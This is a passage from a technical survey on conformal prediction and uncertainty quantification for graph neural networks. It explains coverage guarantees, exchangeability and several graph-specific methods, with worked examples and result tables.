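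No one has yet proved that the resampled ensembles are consistent. Jeong and Donnat proved that their link probabilities converge to the true ones when each node's nearest neighbours in hidden position are known, but their proof doesn't cover the predictions of networks trained on the new graphs. Jain and Bates's proof requires independent data and a model that can represent the true probabilities exactly. The method also takes a lot of computation. On ogbn-arxiv, which has 169,343 nodes, generating the 25 graphs took about 2.3 hours before any of the 100 networks could be trained.

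Standard benchmarks can't settle the question because each uses a single fixed graph. Meneghini and colleagues suggest building benchmarks from real networks as they grow. Schweinberger and colleagues argue that growth may be the wrong test, since networks of different sizes often follow different processes, and that observing many graphs of similar size may be better. Researchers could run a small version of such a test on the 24 protein graphs that Hamilton and colleagues used, by training on 5, 10 and then 20 of them and checking whether epistemic uncertainty on the rest falls.

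## Prediction sets with guaranteed coverage

Unlike ensembles, evidence models and detection scores, conformal prediction guarantees how often its predictions will be right. It outputs a set of classes, such as "physics or biology", that contains the true class with a probability the user chooses in advance, called the coverage. The guarantee holds even if the network's class probabilities are poor, although the sets are then larger. It does require exchangeability, the condition that the order of the observations doesn't matter.

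### From scores to sets

The usual version, split conformal prediction, needs labelled nodes that the network has not trained on. Suppose there are 99 of these calibration nodes and the target coverage is 90%.

1. Train the network, then leave it unchanged.
2. Score each calibration node by how badly the prediction fits its true class. A simple score is 1 minus the probability of that class.
3. Sort the 99 scores and use the 90th smallest as the threshold.
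4. For a new node, compute the same score for every class as if it were the true one. The prediction set consists of all classes whose score is no higher than the threshold.

If the threshold is 0.75, the set includes every class with a probability of at least 0.25. A paper with probabilities of 0.90, 0.06 and 0.04 gets a set with one class, and a paper with 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10 gets a set with two.

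For $n$ calibration nodes and a permitted error rate $\alpha$, the threshold is the $k$-th smallest score, with

$$k=\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil,$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. If $k$ is larger than $n$, the threshold is infinite and the set contains every class. With a 90% target, this happens when there are fewer than nine calibration nodes.

The guarantee is that the set $C$ of a new node contains its true class $Y$ with probability

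$$P(Y\in C)\ \ge\ 1-\alpha.$$

The guarantee follows from ranking the new node's true-class score together with the 99 calibration scores. If the 100 nodes are exchangeable and no scores are tied, the new score is equally likely to be in any position from smallest to largest. The set contains the true class exactly when the new score is among the 90 smallest, because then at most 89 calibration scores lie below it and it can't exceed the 90th smallest calibration score. The probability of this is 90/100, and ties can only raise it. The nodes don't have to be independent, and the network doesn't have to be accurate.

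The 90% coverage is an average over random choices of calibration nodes. With a single set of 99 calibration nodes, coverage over many new nodes typically differs from 90% by about 3 percentage points. With 1,000 calibration nodes, the typical difference is about 1 point.

### When connected nodes are exchangeable

*Uncertainty Quantification over Graph with Conformalized Graph Neural Networks* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2023) proves that exchangeability holds in the transductive setting if the calibration nodes are chosen at random.

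The exchangeability argument treats the graph, the features and the labels as fixed. The nodes left over after training form a pool. The network used these nodes' features and links but not their labels, and its output doesn't depend on which of them are later used for calibration. Each node in the pool therefore has one fixed score for its true class. A random split then assigns some of these nodes to calibration and the rest to testing. Every possible selection is equally likely, so the calibration and test scores are exchangeable.

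The guarantee still holds when links give neighbours similar scores, because each node is still equally likely to be drawn for calibration. The training nodes don't have to be a random sample. Researchers could pick 20 papers per class for training, as Kipf and Welling did on Cora, and still get a valid guarantee by splitting the remaining papers at random into calibration and test sets.

Training must not use the calibration labels. A network trained on them would fit them unusually well, so the threshold would be too low and the sets for test nodes too small. For the same reason, researchers should fit corrections such as temperature scaling on nodes outside the calibration set.

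The argument fails when nodes arrive after calibration. In the three-paper example from the first section, B's probability of physics fell from 0.82 to 0.27 when C joined the graph. If B is in the calibration set and its label is physics, its score rises from 0.18 to 0.73, and a threshold based on the old score is out of date.

The coverage guarantee also fails when people choose which nodes to label instead of sampling them at random. Suppose they label only well-cited papers and set the threshold at 0.4 because 90% of these papers have scores below it. If only 70% of little-cited papers have scores below 0.4, coverage for them will be 70%, and no one could detect this from the calibration labels. Changes over time cause a similar problem, because older calibration nodes may come from a different distribution than current test nodes.

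### The first methods for graphs

In *Distribution Free Prediction Sets for Node Classification* (2022), Clarkson used neighbourhood adaptive prediction sets (NAPS) for nodes that join the graph later. NAPS calibrates each new node using only nearby calibration nodes, which are more likely to resemble it. *Conformal Prediction* (2024), a benchmark study, notes that the weights for calibration nodes may depend on the links but not on the node features. Clarkson reported smaller sets and more even coverage than with plain conformal prediction, but warned that sets could be large in sparse networks.

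For a useful set at a 90% coverage target, a node needs at least nine calibration nodes nearby, but a typical paper in Cora has only about four neighbours. *Graph-Localized Coverage for Conformal Prediction on Inductive Graphs* (Xu, Lu and Giannakis, 2026) reports tests in which sets from a version of NAPS contained an average of 6.8 of Cora's seven classes and all 18 classes of Roman-Empire. Such sets almost always contain the true class, but they have no practical use because they rule out few or no classes.

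Zargarbashi, Antonelli and Bojchevski took a different approach in 2023 with DAPS, which keeps one threshold but averages scores over neighbours:

$$\hat s_i(y)=(1-\lambda)\,s_i(y)+\lambda\,\operatorname{mean}\{s_j(y): j \text{ is a neighbour of } i\}.$$

Here $s_i(y)$ is the score of class $y$ at node $i$, and $\lambda$ sets the influence of the neighbours. Suppose a physics paper has a score of 0.8 for physics, but its neighbours average 0.2. With $\lambda=0.5$, its physics score falls to 0.5. If such corrections are common, they lower the threshold and exclude more wrong classes. In the random-split setting, the guarantee still holds because the averaging uses no calibration or test labels. However, averaging relies on homophily to shrink the sets, and could enlarge them where neighbours usually differ in class.

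Huang and colleagues trained the correction instead. Their method, CF-GNN, feeds the first network's class probabilities into a second GNN, which learns to make the prediction sets smaller. For this they set aside some calibration nodes and divide them in two. One part provides a trial threshold $\hat\eta$, and the other shows how large the resulting sets would be. Since a count of classes has no useful gradient, training uses a smooth version in which class $y$ adds

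$$\frac{1}{1+\exp\big((s(y)-\hat\eta)/\tau\big)}$$

to the size. This is close to 1 when the score is well below the threshold and close to 0 when it is well above. The nodes used here play no part in the final calibration, so the guarantee is preserved.

At a 95% target, CF-GNN reduced the average prediction set on Cora from 3.80 to 1.76 classes. Across eight graphs, the average reduction was 54%. Much of the gain on Cora didn't require the graph, since a trained correction that ignored the links reduced the average to 2.35 classes. GATS, one of the temperature methods described earlier, reached 1.82 when Huang and colleagues adjusted its probability cut-off to give 95% coverage. Conformal prediction makes essentially this adjustment using calibration nodes, so combining it with GATS should work almost as well as CF-GNN.

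In the same experiments, Huang and colleagues also formed sets without the adjustment, by adding classes until their corrected probabilities totaled 95%. On PubMed, these sets contained the true class only about 90% of the time, whether the probabilities were corrected with temperature scaling, CaGCN or GATS.

The gain from CF-GNN also depends on the score. Huang and colleagues used a cumulative score, which adds up the class probabilities from the most likely class down to the one being scored. Probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 give scores of 0.6, 0.9 and 1.0. Baghershahi, Wang and colleagues (2026) later compared methods in *GRAPHLCP*, using a simpler standard score for all of them instead and a 90% target.

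| Graph | Cumulative score, 95%: plain | Cumulative score, 95%: CF-GNN | Simpler score, 90%: plain | Simpler score, 90%: CF-GNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DBLP | 2.43 | 1.23 | 1.16 | 1.82 |
| Computers | 3.56 | 1.81 | 1.08 | 3.56 |

The lower target partly explains why plain conformal prediction includes fewer classes per set in the second comparison, but not why CF-GNN makes the sets larger. Much of CF-GNN's original advantage may have come from compensating for a score that works poorly with GNNs. SNAPS, an extension of DAPS that also uses feature similarity, produced sets of the same average size as plain conformal prediction on DBLP, PubMed and Cora_ML, a version of Cora with 2,995 papers.

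Zargarbashi and Bojchevski's *Conformal Inductive Graph Neural Networks* (2024) restored the standard guarantee for arriving nodes by recomputing the calibration scores on the current graph, so that a new node affects the calibration and test scores in the same way. The guarantee requires nodes to arrive in an exchangeable order. The main benefit is valid coverage rather than smaller sets. In their tests, NAPS left a notable proportion of nodes without any prediction set, and its coverage on the rest was much further from the target than their method's.

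### Average and local coverage

Prediction sets can meet a 90% coverage target on average while falling short for many nodes. For example, coverage of 95% on four fifths of the nodes and 70% on the rest averages 90%. Baghershahi and colleagues found that plain conformal prediction includes the true class too rarely for nodes with few same-class neighbours. This fits Liu and colleagues' finding that GNNs tend to be overconfident about such nodes.

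Without further assumptions, no method can guarantee useful sets with 90% coverage for every individual node from a finite sample. A method can guarantee 90% coverage for groups defined in advance by giving each group its own threshold. Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Reweighted Conformal Prediction for Graph Neural Networks*, do this for communities, which are groups of nodes with many links among themselves. They also train a second network to predict the first one's errors and adjust the scores accordingly. Using separate thresholds leaves fewer calibration nodes for each group. If 99 calibration nodes are divided equally among 11 communities, each threshold is the highest of nine scores.

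Researchers often measure local coverage by searching for a group where it is low. Worst-slab coverage is the lowest coverage in any sufficiently large group of nodes whose features, combined with random weights, fall within some range. Huang and colleagues also applied this measure to network properties. On Cora, plain conformal prediction averaged 95% coverage, but its worst coverage was 78% when they grouped papers by PageRank. CF-GNN raised the worst coverage to 94%.

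GraphLCP, proposed by Baghershahi and colleagues, gives more weight to calibration nodes near the test node. It first adds links between nodes with similar representations, so that nodes in sparse regions have more neighbours. A random walk from the test node then selects an anchor node, and calibration nodes close to the anchor get larger weights. The threshold is the lowest value for which calibration nodes with scores at or below it hold at least 90% of the total weight, where the total includes the test node's own weight. Choosing the anchor at random allows the method to keep the guarantee of average coverage.

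GraphLCP averaged 90% coverage on all six node-classification graphs. The table compares worst-slab coverage and average set size.

| Graph | Classes | Worst slab, plain | Worst slab, GraphLCP | Set size, plain | Set size, GraphLCP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora_ML | 7 | 69% | 72% | 0.98 | 2.10 |
| PubMed | 3 | 71% | 80% | 1.09 | 1.82 |
| DBLP | 4 | 75% | 81% | 1.16 | 1.81 |
| Computers | 10 | 72% | 80% | 1.08 | 4.33 |
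| GOOD-WebKB | 5 | 61% | 70% | 4.26 | 4.45 |
| GOOD-CBAS | 4 | 52% | 63% | 1.92 | 2.81 |

Local coverage rises by 3 to 11 percentage points, but on Computers the sets are four times as large. Average coverage there is still 90%, so the extra classes can't be raising coverage for every node. One explanation may be that many nodes receive all ten classes, which happens when the test node's own weight exceeds 10% of the total, because no finite threshold is then high enough. If 37% of nodes received all ten classes and the rest received one each, the average set size would be 4.33, and coverage among the rest would be only 84%.

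A fairer test would raise the target coverage of plain conformal prediction until its sets were as large as GraphLCP's. CalLCP, a local method not designed for graphs, also compares well. Its worst-slab coverage was 79% on PubMed, with an average of 1.15 classes per set, and 73% on Cora_ML, with 1.54. But it did not finish within three days on Computers or DBLP. On DBLP, GraphLCP took 509 seconds and plain conformal prediction took 7.5.

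Worst-slab figures are hard to interpret on small graphs. GOOD-CBAS has only about 210 test nodes, so the lowest coverage among many small groups would fall below 90% by chance even if the true coverage were the same everywhere. Zhang and colleagues reduce this problem by choosing the group on a quarter of the test nodes and measuring coverage on the rest. GraphLCP's local improvement is an experimental result. Its theory gives a reason to weight by the graph but doesn't prove local coverage in the transductive setting.

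### Nodes that arrive one at a time

Xu and colleagues studied a stream of new nodes in which someone reveals each node's true class after the prediction. Their method, GLocalCP, adjusts the threshold $q$ after every label:

$$q_{n+1}=q_n+\eta\,(\text{miss}_n-\alpha),$$

where $\text{miss}_n$ is 1 if the set left out the true class and 0 otherwise, and $\eta$ is the step size. With a 90% target and a step size of 0.05, a miss raises the threshold by 0.045 and a success lowers it by 0.005. One miss therefore cancels out nine successes.

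This rule controls average coverage without exchangeability. Adding up the first $N$ updates and dividing by $\eta N$ gives

$$\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\text{miss}_n-\alpha=\frac{q_{N+1}-q_1}{\eta N}.$$

The average error rate therefore approaches $\alpha$ unless the threshold grows in proportion to $N$. Xu and colleagues prove that the threshold grows no faster than $\sqrt N$, so the difference between the average error rate and $\alpha$ shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt N$.

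A second, local term applies each adjustment mainly to future nodes with similar representations. GLocalCP also divides the scores by an estimate of epistemic uncertainty, measured as the disagreement between repeated runs with dropout. More disagreement lowers the scores, so the prediction set includes more classes. On ogbn-arxiv, this scaling reduced the average set size from 13.88 to 10.56 classes with almost no change in coverage.

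Xu and colleagues trained on about 10% of each graph and used the first 200 nodes to arrive for initial calibration. GLocalCP's coverage was 90% on every graph. The local gap in the table is the largest difference, in percentage points, between the target error rate and the error rate among nodes with similar representations.

| Graph | Coverage, DAPS | Set size, DAPS | Set size, GLocalCP | Gap, DAPS | Gap, updates without local term | Gap, GLocalCP |
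|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 76.6% | 1.93 | 2.53 | 18.5 | 1.6 | 0.9 |
| CiteSeer | 73.4% | 2.15 | 2.97 | 19.8 | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| PubMed | 83.0% | 1.03 | 1.16 | 10.9 | 2.1 | 0.6 |
| Computers | 87.3% | 1.54 | 1.47 | 11.9 | 6.2 | 1.4 |
| Roman-Empire | 76.4% | 5.40 | 5.36 | 22.2 | 4.7 | 1.8 |
| Amazon-ratings | 83.1% | 2.82 | 3.35 | 8.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| ogbn-arxiv | 86.5% | 6.22 | 10.56 | 5.4 | 1.5 | 0.3 |

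DAPS was developed for a fixed graph, and it falls well short of 90% coverage when new nodes keep arriving. GLocalCP reduces the local gap mostly by updating the threshold after every label, and its local term adds a smaller improvement. It therefore depends on a steady supply of true labels, which in practice may arrive late or never.

The theoretical limit on the local gap can also be loose. Its denominator contains the smallest similarity between any two nodes. For example, if that similarity is 0.5, the step size is 0.05 and the highest possible score is 10, the limit is 85 percentage points after 2,000 nodes, which is almost no restriction, and about 10 points after 150,000 nodes. The measured gaps are much smaller.

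### Graphs that change over time

If labels don't arrive continuously, another option is to give less weight to calibration nodes that no longer resemble the test nodes. Wang, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction for Temporal Graph Neural Networks*, adapt a general result on how much coverage this can lose:

$$P(Y\in C)\ \ge\ 1-\alpha-\frac{\sum_i w_i d_i}{1+\sum_i w_i}.$$

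The weight $w_i$ of calibration node $i$ lies between 0 and 1. The distance $d_i$ measures how much the joint distribution of the scores changes when node $i$ and the test node swap places. It is at most 1, and it is 0 when the scores are exchangeable.

Suppose there are 50 recent calibration nodes with a distance of 0.02 and 50 old ones with a distance of 0.20. With equal weights of 1, coverage could fall below the target by up to 11/101, or 10.9 percentage points, so a 95% target guarantees only 84.1% coverage. Ignoring the old nodes reduces the possible shortfall to 1/51, or 2.0 points, but leaves half as many nodes for calibration. In practice nobody knows the distances, so users can't calculate the guaranteed coverage.

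Wang and colleagues' method, NCPNet, averages scores over neighbours in both the graph and time, and learns weights that keep the prediction sets small. Learning the weights makes the theory less applicable, because the bound assumes they are chosen without looking at the data. The table shows coverage and average set size at a 95% target for TGAT, a temporal GNN. For DBLP and IBM, the last column gives the range for two versions of NCPNet, each with one component removed.

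| Dataset | Fixed weights | NCPNet |
|---|---|---|
| WIKI | 100%, 1.99 classes | 97%, 1.31 classes |
| REDDIT | 100%, 1.76 classes | 97%, 1.07 classes |
| DBLP | 97%, 3.66 classes | 95–96%, 3.12–3.44 classes |
| IBM | 100%, 1.66 classes | 95–96%, 1.08–1.24 classes |

NCPNet's sets are clearly smaller, but its coverage is sensitive to the settings. Wang and colleagues tried 16 combinations of the two averaging weights on DBLP, and only the combination they recommend reached 95% coverage, at 95.03%.

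The experiments are also weak evidence that change over time makes plain conformal prediction fail. On the IBM data, where the two classes are money laundering and normal activity, its prediction sets contained the true class in 76% of cases and averaged 1.76 classes. At least 76% of the sets must therefore have contained both classes. Those sets are always right, so they account for all of the coverage, and practically every set with a single class must have been wrong. Gradual change is unlikely to cause this, but a programming error such as a reversed score could.

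### Limits of the guarantee

Coverage alone doesn't make a prediction useful. A rule that assigns a set containing every class to a random 90% of nodes and an empty set to the rest has 90% coverage without using any data. The guarantee also doesn't apply to each type of set separately. If half of the sets contain every class and the other half contain a single class that is right 80% of the time, overall coverage is 90%, but a user who acts only on the single-class sets will be wrong 20% of the time.

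The size of a set doesn't show whether the uncertainty is aleatoric or epistemic, so a user can't tell from the set "physics or biology" whether more labels would help. An uncertain prediction can also produce a small set. With the threshold of 0.75 from the first example, a paper gets an empty set if the network assigns each of the seven classes a probability of 1/7, which is the most uncertain prediction possible. And if a paper belongs to a class that was missing from training, no set can contain the true class.

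The guarantee also doesn't protect against deliberate changes to the links. If someone alters a test node's links after calibration, the node's scores can change while the threshold stays the same. *EvA* (Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and colleagues, 2025) presents an attack that searches for such changes and can break the guarantee. The attack needs only the network's outputs, not its weights or gradients.
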